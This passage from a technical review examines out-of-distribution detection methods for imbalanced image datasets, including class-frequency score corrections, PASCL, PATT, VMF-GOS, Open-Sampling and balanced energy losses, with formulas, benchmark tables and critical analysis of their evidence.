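| Energy | Weight | 59.93 | 73.02 |
| ODIN | Weight | 60.69 | 77.73 |

The replacement hardly affects the maximum softmax probability, probably because no class has a large share of the training images when there are 1,000 classes. The largest class in ImageNet-LT, for example, makes up 1.1% of the images.

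The large gain for ODIN comes almost entirely from the weight. At the temperature of 1,000 that Jiang and colleagues used, ODIN scores are nearly identical for all inputs, so the weight determines the ranking. The cosine similarity alone, used as a detection score, gave an average AUROC of 77.65%, practically the same as the corrected ODIN.

These gains depend on which classes are rare. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random choices of tail classes. The gain for GradNorm fell from 4.8 points to 2.7, and the cosine similarity alone averaged 65.5%, well below uncorrected GradNorm at 72.4%. The corrected ODIN would probably have dropped by a similar amount, but Jiang and colleagues do not report it for these runs.

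The correction can also move errors from tail to head classes. The table gives the AUROC of GradNorm separately for the two groups.

| Outliers | Head classes, original (%) | Head classes, corrected (%) | Tail classes, original (%) | Tail classes, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.68 | 87.56 | 82.51 | 93.38 |
| SUN | 73.13 | 68.13 | 75.13 | 81.82 |
| Places | 68.86 | 61.71 | 71.64 | 78.51 |
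| Textures | 51.61 | 52.56 | 58.62 | 69.40 |

Tail classes gain on all four sets, but head classes lose 5 points on SUN and 7 on Places. Before the correction, GradNorm separated tail classes from outliers about as well as it separated head classes, or better, so the correction created a gap between the groups instead of removing one.

Jiang and colleagues also trained on a balanced sample of ImageNet with as many images as the imbalanced one, a control missing from the CIFAR10-LT experiments of Wang and colleagues. All four original scores did worse after imbalanced training, so a smaller training set cannot be the whole explanation. Jiang and colleagues' corrections still helped when the classifier had been trained with methods for long-tailed data.

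*Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) includes the class frequencies in a different kind of score, an estimate of how likely the known classes together are to produce the input. The paper tests this score on CIFAR-10 after removing half of the training images from five of the ten classes. On outliers unlike the known classes, average FPR95 was 19.5%, compared with 40.2% for ASH, an existing method. But an imbalance ratio of 2 is very mild, and comparing the score with a different method does not show how much the class frequencies contributed.

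### Learned corrections in place of frequencies

The correction by class frequency can do serious harm when imbalance is extreme. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* on LiDAR data, which represent a street scene as a cloud of points measured by laser. Their detector must find points that belong to unexpected objects, such as an armchair on the road. Road and buildings account for most points and bicycles for very few, so class sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude.

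Their own method, a successor to that of Jiang and colleagues, learns the correction. It stores a trainable vector for each class and compares each point's logits with these vectors through attention, which computes a weighted mixture of the vectors. It uses the result to derive a weight of at least 1, then multiplies the detection score by this weight. Training adjusts the vectors and the weight together with the detector, using ordinary points and artificial outliers made by raising patches of the road surface.

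The table compares corrections of the energy score on the validation set of STU, a benchmark of road hazards. AP, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more informative than AUROC here because outlier points are very rare.

| Correction | AUROC (%) | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.50 | 56.88 |
| Class frequencies, after Jiang and colleagues | 97.99 | 23.87 |
| Balanced Energy, a correction of the training loss | 98.47 | 57.05 |
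| Learned | 99.37 | 66.54 |

Correcting by the class frequencies more than halved the AP, while the learned correction raised it by almost 10 points. With a different score, which adds an outlier logit for each class, the learned correction raised the AP from 58.7% to 74.2%.

As with ImOOD, the gain does not show that the network has learned a better estimate of the class frequencies. Nothing in the training ties the vectors to those frequencies. The additional layers also learn directly from examples of outliers, so they could improve detection even if all classes were equally common. Li, Xiang and colleagues did not test that case.

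## Separating rare classes from outliers in feature space

The corrections in the previous section act on the classifier's output, so they can't separate a truck from a bicycle if the network gives both the same features. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of networks trained with outlier exposure. When the training data was balanced, the outliers were separate from all ten classes. After training on CIFAR10-LT, they were still separate from airplanes, automobiles and birds, but overlapped heavily with horses and ships. PASCL therefore adds a contrastive loss, which acts on the features directly.

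### Contrastive learning

Cross-entropy compares the network's output for one image with the correct label, while a contrastive loss compares images with each other. The loss for one image, called the anchor, is small when the anchor lies close to its partners and far from the other images in the batch. In supervised contrastive learning, the partners are the other images in the batch with the same label as the anchor.

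A small extra network, the projection head, first turns each feature vector into a vector $z(x)$ of length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The loss for an anchor $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_c(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)} \log \frac{e^{z(x)\cdot z(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(x)} e^{z(x)\cdot z(a)/\tau}}$$

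$P(x)$ is the set of partners, and $A(x)$ is the set of all images that the anchor is compared with, including the partners. The fraction is a softmax over images instead of classes, so the loss is a cross-entropy in which a partner is the correct answer. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near images from far ones. Wang and colleagues use 0.1, so raising an image's cosine similarity to the anchor by 0.1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7.

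### How PASCL treats tail classes, head classes and outliers

In ordinary supervised contrastive learning, every image is an anchor, and auxiliary outliers can form one additional class. Partial and asymmetric supervised contrastive learning (PASCL) instead gives different roles to common classes, rare classes and outliers.

| Image | Pulled towards | Pushed away from |
|---|---|---|
| Tail class | Images of its own class | Other tail classes and outliers |
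| Head class | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outlier | Nothing | Tail classes |

The tail classes are the half of the classes with the fewest training images. On CIFAR10-LT, these are dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

PASCL leaves out the head classes because they already lie apart from the outliers. Head-class images and outliers also make up most of the training data, so a loss over all images would mostly train the network to separate these two groups. The five tail classes have 891 of the 12,406 images in CIFAR10-LT. Trucks would contribute 0.4% of the average loss if every known-class image were an anchor, but they contribute 5.6% when only tail-class images are anchors.

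Outliers are never anchors, so the loss doesn't pull them towards each other. Wang and colleagues made this choice because auxiliary outliers are deliberately diverse and need not have anything in common. The network would have to discard most of what distinguishes a bicycle from a brick wall to place them close together in feature space.

Suppose a batch contains two airplanes, two trucks, a ship, a bicycle and a brick wall, and the last two are auxiliary outliers. The airplanes drop out of the contrastive loss. With the first truck as the anchor and invented cosines, the comparison looks like this:

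| Compared with | Cosine | Exponential | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other truck | 0.8 | 2,981 | 70.5% |
| Bicycle | 0.7 | 1,097 | 25.9% |
| Ship | 0.5 | 148 | 3.5% |
| Brick wall | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1% |

The loss is −log 0.705, or 0.35. The strength of each push is proportional to the share in the last column. The push away from the bicycle is therefore about seven times as strong as the push away from the ship, and the push away from the brick wall is negligible. If training lowers the bicycle's cosine to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.06.

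PASCL adds this term to the outlier exposure loss with a weight of 0.1. Detection still uses the classifier's output, so the contrastive term can help only through the features it shares with the classifier. PASCL also has a second branch of layers that classifies known classes and does not affect detection.

### How much the restrictions help

Wang and colleagues varied the share of classes that count as tail classes. At 100%, the contrastive loss covers all known classes, and at 0% only outlier exposure remains. The table gives averages over the six sets of test outliers, and FPR95 follows the rejection convention.

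| Classes covered | CIFAR10-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR10-LT, FPR95 (%) | CIFAR100-LT, AUROC (%) | CIFAR100-LT, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.73 | 33.05 | 72.95 | 67.86 |
| 60% | 90.44 | 32.90 | 73.24 | 67.59 |
| 50% | 91.10 | 32.63 | 73.54 | 66.92 |
| 40% | 90.66 | 33.30 | 72.76 | 68.37 |
| 0% | 89.45 | 35.21 | 72.62 | 68.69 |

On CIFAR10-LT, applying the loss to all classes raises AUROC by only 0.3 points over outlier exposure, while applying it to just the rarer half raises AUROC by 1.65 points. The FPR95 results are weaker evidence for leaving out head classes, because FPR95 falls by 2.2 points when the loss covers all classes and by 2.6 points when it covers the rarer half.

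In the main results, which average six training runs, AUROC on CIFAR10-LT rises by 1.2 points, from 89.77% to 90.99%. The standard deviations between runs are 0.3 and 0.2, so this gain is probably real. On CIFAR100-LT, AUROC rises from 72.91% to 73.32%. This gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.7 between outlier exposure runs, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

A further experiment tested the two restrictions separately, with house numbers as the outliers. The table gives the AUROC and its standard deviation over six runs.

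| Contrastive loss | CIFAR10-LT (%) | CIFAR100-LT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.10 ± 1.01 | 77.61 ± 3.26 |
| Ordinary | 95.34 ± 1.58 | 78.05 ± 2.12 |
| Head classes left out | 95.01 ± 1.25 | 79.46 ± 1.83 |
| Outliers not pulled together | 94.91 ± 1.43 | 79.54 ± 2.38 |
| Both restrictions | 96.63 ± 0.90 | 80.19 ± 2.19 |

On CIFAR10-LT, excluding only head-class images or only outliers as anchors does not help, probably because tail-class images dominate the loss only when both are excluded. A random batch of 256 known-class images contains about 18 from tail classes. If PASCL excluded only head-class images, roughly 256 outliers would far outnumber those 18, and the loss would mostly pull outliers together. If it excluded only outliers, 93% of the anchors would come from head classes.

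On CIFAR100-LT, the differences are too small relative to the variation between runs to rank the versions. Wang and colleagues chose house numbers as the outliers because PASCL gains most on them, so the effects on other outliers are probably smaller.

PASCL addresses the problem of tail-class images being rejected as outliers, but has no specific mechanism for outliers that look like head classes. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* adds a second contrastive loss for these, which uses outliers as anchors and pushes them away from head-class images. It also pulls the outliers towards a shared learned vector, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues recommend.

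The same paper argues against a single temperature for all classes. It lowers the temperature during training according to class size:

$$\hat\tau_c = \tau\left[1-\sqrt{\frac{e}{E}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_c}{\sqrt{\sum_j n_j^2}}}\;\right]$$

where $e$ is the current epoch, $E$ is the total number of epochs and $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$. By the end of training on CIFAR10-LT, the temperature has fallen by 89% for airplanes but by only 9% for trucks. The adjustment therefore mainly strengthens the push between outliers and the largest classes, and changes little for the rarest.

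### Too few images to define a region

A contrastive loss can gather the 50 training trucks into a tight group away from the outliers, but new trucks may still land outside it. Lyu and colleagues described the same gap between training and test scores for linear classifiers. Udayangani and colleagues argue that so few images are not enough for a network to learn features that distinguish tail classes. Contrastive training usually adds altered copies of each image, such as crops, but these copies show the same 50 trucks.

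Udayangani and colleagues use knowledge from a pretrained network to separate rare classes from outliers. Two other methods use only the training data and add artificial points in feature space. PATT adds points to the known classes, and VMF-GOS also adds artificial outliers around them. To place these points, both methods model the region each class occupies with a von Mises–Fisher distribution.

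### The von Mises–Fisher distribution

Vectors of length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere. A von Mises–Fisher distribution describes a round cloud of points on that surface, densest at its centre and thinning out equally in every direction. Its density at a point $z$ is

$$f(z) = Z_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot z}$$

The unit vector $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud, and the concentration $\kappa$ sets how tight it is. The constant $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1 in $d$ dimensions. At $\kappa = 0$, the points spread evenly over the sphere. At $\kappa = 10$, the density 60 degrees from the centre is 0.7% of the density at the centre.

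The von Mises–Fisher distribution suits rare classes because it has few parameters to estimate. For vectors of 512 numbers, a Gaussian needs a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries, while a von Mises–Fisher distribution describes the spread with the single number $\kappa$. It also ignores the length of the feature vector, which often increases with class frequency, according to *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026).

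The drawback is that each class must fit a rigid shape, a single round cloud. If trucks seen from the front and from the side form two separate groups, the cloud has to cover both groups and the space between them. Anudeep and Sundaresan raise this concern about the usual distribution-based classifiers.

### PATT: unlimited artificial examples

In *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, He, Peng and colleagues (2024) present PATT (Prioritizing Attention to Tail). They argue that earlier methods improve detection at the expense of head classes, and aim to enrich the tail classes instead. PATT fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution to each known class, then trains as if on unlimited examples drawn from it.

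With an infinitely large batch, the sums in the contrastive loss become averages. He and colleagues start from a version that averages over the partners inside the logarithm, so the loss for an image with vector $z$ and class $y$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(z,y) = -\log\frac{\pi_y\,G_y(z)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,G_j(z)}, \qquad G_j(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}\big]$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the training set, and the average runs over artificial examples $z'$ of class $j$. No sampling is necessary, because the average has an exact formula. Multiplying the density $Z_d(\kappa_j)\,e^{\kappa_j\mu_j\cdot z'}$ by $e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}$ gives another exponential of the same form, with the vector $\kappa_j\mu_j + z/\tau$ in place of $\kappa_j\mu_j$. Its integral over the sphere is known, which gives

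$$G_j(z) = \frac{Z_d(\kappa_j)}{Z_d(\lVert \kappa_j\mu_j + z/\tau\rVert)}$$

The result has the same form as Menon and colleagues' logit-adjusted loss, with $\log G_j$ in place of the logit. It therefore makes the network compensate for class frequency in feature space, much as logit adjustment does at the output.

Unlike PASCL, PATT uses its contrastive loss only to separate known classes from each other, and the loss does not include outliers. PATT handles outliers with an ordinary outlier exposure term, which still requires auxiliary images.

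PATT also trains the classifier with a logit-adjusted loss that divides the logits by a temperature of 0.7. After training, feature calibration multiplies each number in the feature vector by a fixed weight between 0 and 2. To find the weights, He and colleagues measure how much each feature contributes to the correct class's logit on known-class images and to the predicted class's logit on auxiliary outliers. They divide the contributions by class frequency and subtract the outliers' contributions. This gives larger weights to features that matter for rare classes and smaller weights to those that make outliers look like known classes. The detection score is the energy computed from the reweighted features.

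### PATT's results

He and colleagues use the same FPR95 convention as Wang and colleagues, so the figures are comparable.

| Training set | Method | AUROC (%) | FPR95, rejection (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | PASCL | 90.99 | 33.36 | 77.08 |
| CIFAR10-LT | PATT | 91.62 | 29.89 | 84.77 |
| CIFAR100-LT | PASCL | 73.32 | 67.44 | 43.10 |
| CIFAR100-LT | PATT | 76.25 | 62.94 | 50.07 |
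| ImageNet-LT | PASCL | 68.00 | 87.53 | 45.49 |
| ImageNet-LT | PATT | 74.13 | 80.57 | 55.14 |

PATT improves accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Its AUROC gain is small on CIFAR10-LT and larger on the other two datasets. On CIFAR100-LT, more than half of the AUROC gain comes from the house-number images, where AUROC rises from 80.2% to 90.2%. Without them, the average gain drops from 2.9 points to 1.5.

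PATT's gain on ImageNet-LT depends heavily on the detection score. When it uses the maximum softmax probability instead of energy, its AUROC is 70.7% and its lead over PASCL falls from 6.1 points to 2.7.

PATT's name suggests that its advantage should lie in the tail classes, but on ImageNet-LT it is in the head classes.

| Method | Head-class accuracy (%) | Tail-class accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
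| Outlier exposure | 54.29 | 20.90 |
| PASCL | 54.73 | 36.26 |
| PATT | 69.72 | 34.19 |

These figures partly support He and colleagues' complaint about earlier methods, since PASCL's head-class accuracy is 15 points below PATT's. But outlier exposure alone gives slightly lower head-class accuracy than PASCL, so PASCL's contrastive loss is probably not the cause of the gap.

He and colleagues also tested what the artificial examples contribute. The table compares ordinary supervised contrastive learning with PATT's version. Both use the logit-adjusted classifier loss, without feature calibration.

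| Training set | AUROC, ordinary (%) | AUROC, artificial examples (%) | Tail accuracy, ordinary (%) | Tail accuracy, artificial examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 84.70 | 91.06 | 70.77 | 70.00 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 72.10 | 75.48 | 27.12 | 27.12 |
| ImageNet-LT | 72.74 | 73.77 | 31.58 | 33.17 |

The artificial examples improve detection on all three datasets but hardly change accuracy on the tail classes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they make up for missing variety among rare images. The large gain on CIFAR10-LT also starts from a weak baseline, since outlier exposure alone reaches 89.8%. Most of the improvement in tail accuracy comes from other parts of PATT. Adding the logit-adjusted loss to ordinary contrastive learning raises tail accuracy from 9.2% to 31.6% on ImageNet-LT, and feature calibration raises it from 70.0% to 79.7% on CIFAR10-LT.

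PATT's artificial examples should add little new variety, because PATT estimates each cloud from the same few images, and small samples look more concentrated than the classes they come from. With $n$ images in a tight cloud, the usual estimate of $\kappa$ is too high by a factor of about $n/(n-1)$, an excess of 2% for 50 truck images but 25% for a class with five images. Artificial examples of such a small class would therefore vary less than real ones.

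### PATT and PASCL on medical images

Anudeep and Sundaresan reran both methods on photographs of the retina, skin lesions and stained tissue, with an imbalance ratio of 50. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and used everyday photographs as auxiliary outliers. The table gives the average AUROC over five kinds of test outliers.

| Method | Retina (%) | Skin (%) | Tissue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
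| Outlier exposure | 70.77 | 67.87 | 72.44 |
| PASCL | 79.09 | 80.94 | 81.60 |
| PATT | 75.61 | 66.09 | 71.19 |

PASCL detects outliers better than PATT on all three datasets, and outlier exposure does so on two of them. PATT keeps its advantage in classification, where its accuracy averaged over classes is 12 to 20 points higher than PASCL's.

The experiment is limited evidence about detection because its test outliers include artificially damaged images of known classes, which are a change of conditions rather than new classes. On classes held out from training, all three methods had AUROCs between 45% and 61%, and PATT beat PASCL on two of the three datasets. Anudeep and Sundaresan also ran these methods as baselines for their own, and the best settings for medical images may differ from those for CIFAR.

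Their own method reuses the ratio $G_j$, taking its logarithm with $\tau = 1$ as the classifier's logit. This lets the decision boundary depend on how tight each class is, whereas the usual von Mises–Fisher classifier compares only cosines. Within their system, replacing the usual classifier with this one raised the AUROC from 83.0% to 91.4% on the retina images, but only from 88.9% to 89.1% on the tissue images.

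### VMF-GOS: artificial outliers

Auxiliary images can be expensive to collect, and privacy rules may prevent their use. *VMF-GOS* replaces them with artificial outliers in feature space. The idea goes back to VOS (2022), which fits a Gaussian to each class and samples points that are unlikely under it. According to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), VOS generates feature vectors instead of images because feature space has far fewer dimensions, which makes generation easier.

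VMF-GOS fits von Mises–Fisher distributions and places outliers in a ring around each class. It relies on an approximation for tight clouds in many dimensions. If $t$ is the cosine between an example and the centre of its class, then

$$\xi = 2\kappa(1-t)$$

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. This distribution has a mean of $d-1$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(d-1)}$. The method then takes four steps:

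1. Draw $\xi$ at random between two and three standard deviations above the mean.
2. Convert it into a cosine, $t = 1-\xi/(2\kappa)$.
3. Choose a random unit vector $v$ perpendicular to the class centre $\mu$.
4. Combine the two into the outlier $t\mu+\sqrt{1-t^2}\,v$.

For $d = 128$ and $\kappa = 1000$, the mean of $\xi$ is 127 and the ring runs from 159 to 175. This puts a typical member of the class about 20.5° from the centre and the artificial outliers between 23° and 24°, only just outside the class. VMF-GOS creates the same number of outliers for every class, regardless of its size.

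The contrastive loss is similar to PATT's, with the artificial outliers added to the denominator:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\pi_y\,G_y(z)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,G_j(z)+\sum_m O_m(z)}$$

$O_m(z)$ grows as the image's vector $z$ approaches artificial outlier $m$. It has no factor for class frequency, so its weight relative to the term for the image's own class is 100 times as large for a truck as for an airplane on CIFAR10-LT. PASCL prioritizes tail classes by leaving out the head classes, whereas VMF-GOS keeps all classes and weights them. VMF-GOS also trains with a logit-adjusted loss like PATT's and a loss that separates the energies of real features from those of artificial outliers.

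### Artificial outliers around very small classes

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) argues that the artificial outliers in VOS depend on the learned feature space and may overlap with normal data. It proposes placing outliers along directions in which real features vary little. A rough calculation suggests that the objection also applies to VMF-GOS when classes are very small.

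Suppose the method estimates $\mu$ and $\kappa$ only from the $n$ training images of a class. New images lie further from the estimated centre than from the true one, and the estimated $\kappa$ is too high. Together, these errors raise the typical $\xi$ of a new image from $d-1$ to about

$$(d-1)\,\frac{n+1}{n-1}$$

With 128 dimensions and 50 images, this value is 132, below the ring's inner edge at 159. With five images it is 191, beyond the outer edge at 175, so the artificial outliers would lie closer to the class centre than a typical new member of the class. This calculation assumes fixed features and perfectly round clouds, so the overlap in a trained network may be smaller. But CIFAR100-LT has classes this small, where the method could teach the network to reject images it should accept.

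### Comparison with real auxiliary images

On CIFAR10-LT, VMF-GOS and PATT have nearly the same AUROC (91.65% and 91.62%) and the same accuracy (84.8%), but VMF-GOS has a slightly worse FPR95, at 31.4% against 29.9%. EAT, which uses real auxiliary images and several outlier classes, detects outliers better, with an AUROC of 92.9% in the same comparison, but its accuracy is lower, at 81.3%.

On CIFAR100-LT, VMF-GOS has the highest average AUROC of the methods compared, but the results for the individual sets of outliers differ widely.

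| Test outliers | Outlier exposure (%) | PASCL (%) | PATT (%) | VMF-GOS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 76.71 | 76.01 | 76.86 | 71.10 |
| House numbers | 77.61 | 80.19 | 90.21 | 98.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.23 | 62.33 | 63.12 | 63.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 68.04 | 68.20 | 71.02 | 71.65 |
| LSUN | 77.10 | 77.19 | 78.46 | 89.52 |
| Places365 | 75.80 | 76.02 | 77.85 | 67.94 |
| Average of all six | 72.91 | 73.32 | 76.25 | 77.05 |

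VMF-GOS leads because of its results on the house numbers and LSUN. On the other four sets, its average AUROC is 68.6%, compared with 70.7% for outlier exposure and 72.2% for PATT. An operator who doesn't know what outliers to expect has little reason to prefer VMF-GOS based on these results, unless real auxiliary images are unavailable.

The test sets may not be identical either, because *VMF-GOS* copies most of its competitors' results from earlier papers. On CIFAR10-LT with Places365 as outliers, its AUROC is slightly higher than that of outlier exposure (90.9% against 90.1%), but its AUPR is much lower (89.2% against 95.2%). AUPR depends on the relative numbers of in-distribution and outlier images, so the difference would be explained if *VMF-GOS* used fewer Places365 images.

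The detection score matters even more for VMF-GOS than for PATT. VMF-GOS uses a version of ODIN that slightly alters each test image to raise the predicted class's probability, then computes an energy score from the altered image. This requires an extra backward and forward pass per image. With the plain energy score, the AUROC on CIFAR100-LT falls from 77.1% to 70.3%, below the 71.5% of a baseline without any of the method's three losses.

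That baseline also shows that artificial outliers may account for little of the result. Trained without any outliers, it reaches 71.5% on CIFAR100-LT with ODIN, close to outlier exposure. Rescaling the weights of its final layer, an existing remedy for class imbalance, raises this to 75.2%. The full method adds another 1.8 points.

The contrastive loss in VMF-GOS introduces both PATT's artificial class members and the artificial outliers. Adding this loss to the baseline raises the AUROC by 6.0 points on CIFAR10-LT and 2.1 on CIFAR100-LT, but the published tests do not measure their effects separately. The energy loss, which depends on the artificial outliers, adds 0.7 and 1.2 points, respectively, when the other losses are already in use.

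VMF-GOS compares well with other methods that use no auxiliary images. DARL, which makes artificial outliers by mixing training images, has a lower AUROC, at 88.7% on CIFAR10-LT and 70.4% on CIFAR100-LT. *VMF-GOS* attributes this to mixed images that still resemble the known classes and overlap with the rare ones. But PASCL without auxiliary images reached 88.9% on CIFAR10-LT with the best of six detection scores, so a method with no artificial outliers can match DARL and come within 3 points of VMF-GOS if its score is well chosen.

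## What to teach the classifier about outliers

A method that trains on auxiliary outliers needs a target for them, which is the output the classifier should learn to give for an image that belongs to none of its classes. Wang and colleagues' comparison showed that the choice of target makes little difference to AUROC on balanced data. The target matters more when classes are imbalanced, mainly because it determines whether correcting for class frequency can improve detection. The correction helps a classifier with an outlier class but does not improve outlier exposure.

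The table lists six targets and what each would mean for a bicycle among the auxiliary outliers for CIFAR10-LT.

| Target | What the classifier learns to output for the bicycle |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 10% for every class |
| Class frequencies | 40.3% for airplane, 0.4% for truck |
| Random labels against the imbalance | A new random label each epoch: truck 13% of the time, airplane 0.1% |
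| Balanced energy | A high energy, especially if the bicycle resembles a class that attracts many outliers |
| One outlier class | All probability on an eleventh class |
| Several outlier classes | All probability on one of several extra classes |

### Equal probabilities

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give every class equal probability on an outlier, which assumes that an outlier resembles no known class more than any other. This target affects rare classes far more than common ones. In CIFAR10-LT, trucks make up 0.4% of the labelled images. If the outlier term has a weight of 0.5, as Hendrycks and colleagues chose for images, each of the ten classes receives a tenth of that, or 0.05. Outliers then contribute about 12 times as much training weight to the answer "truck" as trucks do, but only an eighth as much to "airplane" as airplanes do.

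This does no harm where the network can tell trucks from outliers. To see what happens where it can't, suppose the network minimises the loss exactly. Its probability for class $c$ is then that class's share of all the training weight at input $x$:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\pi_c\,P(x\mid c) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,P_{\text{aux}}(x)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(x\mid j) + \lambda\,P_{\text{aux}}(x)}$$

Here $P_{\text{aux}}(x)$ is the likelihood of the input $x$ under the auxiliary outliers, just as $P(x\mid c)$ is its likelihood under class $c$. An ambiguous truck picture, equally likely under the truck class and the auxiliary outliers and impossible under every other class, gets a top probability of 0.11. An equally ambiguous airplane gets 0.50, and a clear outlier, unlike any known class, gets 0.10. A threshold can therefore separate the ambiguous airplane from the clear outlier, but can barely separate the ambiguous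 truck from it.

### Class frequencies

Hendrycks and colleagues suggested class frequencies as a possible training target for outliers when the classes are unequal in size. Jiang and colleagues' argument about detection scores supports this choice, because if an outlier carries no information about the known classes, their frequencies are the best guess. But training on this target pushes outliers towards "airplane", a label that missed outliers already tend to get. In the calculation above, the classifier would also label the ambiguous truck "airplane", with the same top probability of 0.40 as the clear outlier.

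The evidence on this target conflicts. *Open-Sampling* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2022) used it as a baseline on CIFAR10-LT, where it raised AUROC from 75.2% to 84.2% compared with ordinary training but lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 66.7%. Miao and colleagues report an AUROC of 92.1% and an accuracy of 74.3% for a class-frequency method they attribute to Jiang and colleagues, both slightly better than outlier exposure with equal probabilities.

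Different detection scores may explain part of the disagreement. Wei, Tao and colleagues used the maximum softmax probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable and is 0.40 for an outlier whose predicted probabilities match the class frequencies exactly. Jiang and colleagues' score subtracts the class frequencies first, so the same outlier scores zero.

### Random labels that counter the imbalance

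Open-Sampling gives each auxiliary outlier a random known class as its label. This sounds harmful, but Wei, Tao and colleagues prove that if every class is equally likely, the best possible classifier still chooses the same labels. If outliers make up a fraction $m$ of the combined training set, the combined probability of input $x$ and label $y$ is

$$P_{\text{mix}}(x,y) = (1-m)\,P(x,y) + \frac{m}{K}\,P_{\text{out}}(x)$$

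The second term is the same for every label, so the label with the highest probability doesn't change. The theorem doesn't cover confidence, which can fall a lot, as it does for the ambiguous truck.

Equal random labels leave trucks rare in the combined training set. Open-Sampling therefore draws rare classes more often, with probability

$$\Gamma_c = \frac{\alpha-\pi_c}{K\alpha-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ must be at least the share of the largest class. At that minimum, the random labels even out the class sizes with the fewest outliers. As $\alpha$ grows, the label probabilities approach equality. By default, $\alpha$ is the sum of the largest and smallest class shares. On CIFAR10-LT, an outlier is then labeled as a truck with probability 13.1%, a ship with probability 13.0% and an airplane with probability 0.13%.

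The loss for each random label also has a weight of $K\,\Gamma_c$. Averaged over the draws, the loss for an outlier is

$$K\sum_c \Gamma_c^2\,\big(-\log p_c(x')\big)$$

Its minimum is at probabilities proportional to $\Gamma_c^2$, or about 15% for truck and almost nothing for airplane. On average, Open-Sampling is therefore equivalent to outlier exposure with this fixed target, and the random labels only add noise. This fits an experiment by Wei, Tao and colleagues in which accuracy improved almost as much when each outlier kept the same label throughout training, provided there were enough outliers.

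They tested detection with ten sets of outliers, three of which consisted of noise.

| Training on CIFAR10-LT | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.20 | 71.83 |
| Class frequencies as the target | 84.15 | 66.74 |
| Open-Sampling, default $\alpha$ | 92.40 | 77.62 |
| Open-Sampling, $\alpha = 5$ | 94.26 | 75.16 |

At $\alpha = 5$, the labels are almost equally likely, with 9.4% for airplanes and 10.2% for trucks. This version has the better AUROC and the lower accuracy, so favouring rare classes seems to help classification but not detection. Favouring them too strongly can also hurt classification, since labels concentrated on the very rarest classes improved accuracy on the smallest class but lowered it on the others.

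### An energy penalty that depends on the class

Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, observe that auxiliary outliers are themselves unevenly distributed, because a trained classifier assigns far more of them to some classes than to others. Their method first runs such a classifier on the auxiliary outliers and records the share $q_c$ that it assigns to each class. Each outlier then gets a number $Z$, which is large if the outlier resembles a class that attracts many others:

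$$Z(x') = \sum_c p_c(x')\,q_c$$

EnergyOE penalises outliers whose energy is below a margin $m_{\text{out}}$. Balanced energy raises both the margin and the weight of the penalty in proportion to $Z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[Z(x')\,\max\{0,\; m_{\text{out}} + a\,Z(x') - E(x')\}^2\Big]$$

The published formula has the energy and the margin in the opposite order, which would lower the energy of outliers. The order here follows the paper's description.

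Suppose the classifier knows only airplanes and trucks and labels 90% of the auxiliary outliers "airplane". If it assigns a bicycle a 0.953 probability of being an airplane, the bicycle's $Z$ is 0.86. An outlier with the same probability of being a truck has a $Z$ of 0.14. If both have an energy of −6, with $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ and $a = 2$, their penalties are 6.4 and 0.22, whereas EnergyOE would give both a penalty of 1. Balanced energy thus penalizes outliers more when they resemble popular classes and less when they resemble trucks. The method assumes that future outliers will resemble the same classes as the auxiliary ones.

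On CIFAR10-LT, the method raised AUROC from 91.92% to 92.56%, lowered FPR95 (rejection) from 33.8% to 30.6% and raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.2%. When Choi and colleagues inverted the weighting so that outliers resembling unpopular classes got the larger penalty, AUROC fell to 90.75% and accuracy to 64.2%. On balanced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method improved AUROC by less than 0.1 points. These results are consistent with a small benefit specific to imbalance.

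The training schedule made a larger difference. EnergyOE had an AUROC of 89.3% on CIFAR10-LT when trained from scratch and 91.9% when Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained classifier. For outlier exposure, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC from 89.8% to 85.0%. Which of these two targets does better therefore depends on the schedule. The schedule probably also explains why Miao and colleagues report a higher AUROC for EnergyOE than Wang and colleagues do, since Miao and colleagues' figure equals the fine-tuned one.

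Choi and colleagues also added a second training stage with logit adjustment, which raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.4% without changing the detection results.

### An outlier class

A classifier with an outlier class has $K+1$ outputs, and auxiliary outliers carry the label $K+1$. The predicted probability of this class is the detection score. Labeling outliers this way requires no assumption about how they relate to the known classes, but it does assume that one class can cover all outliers.

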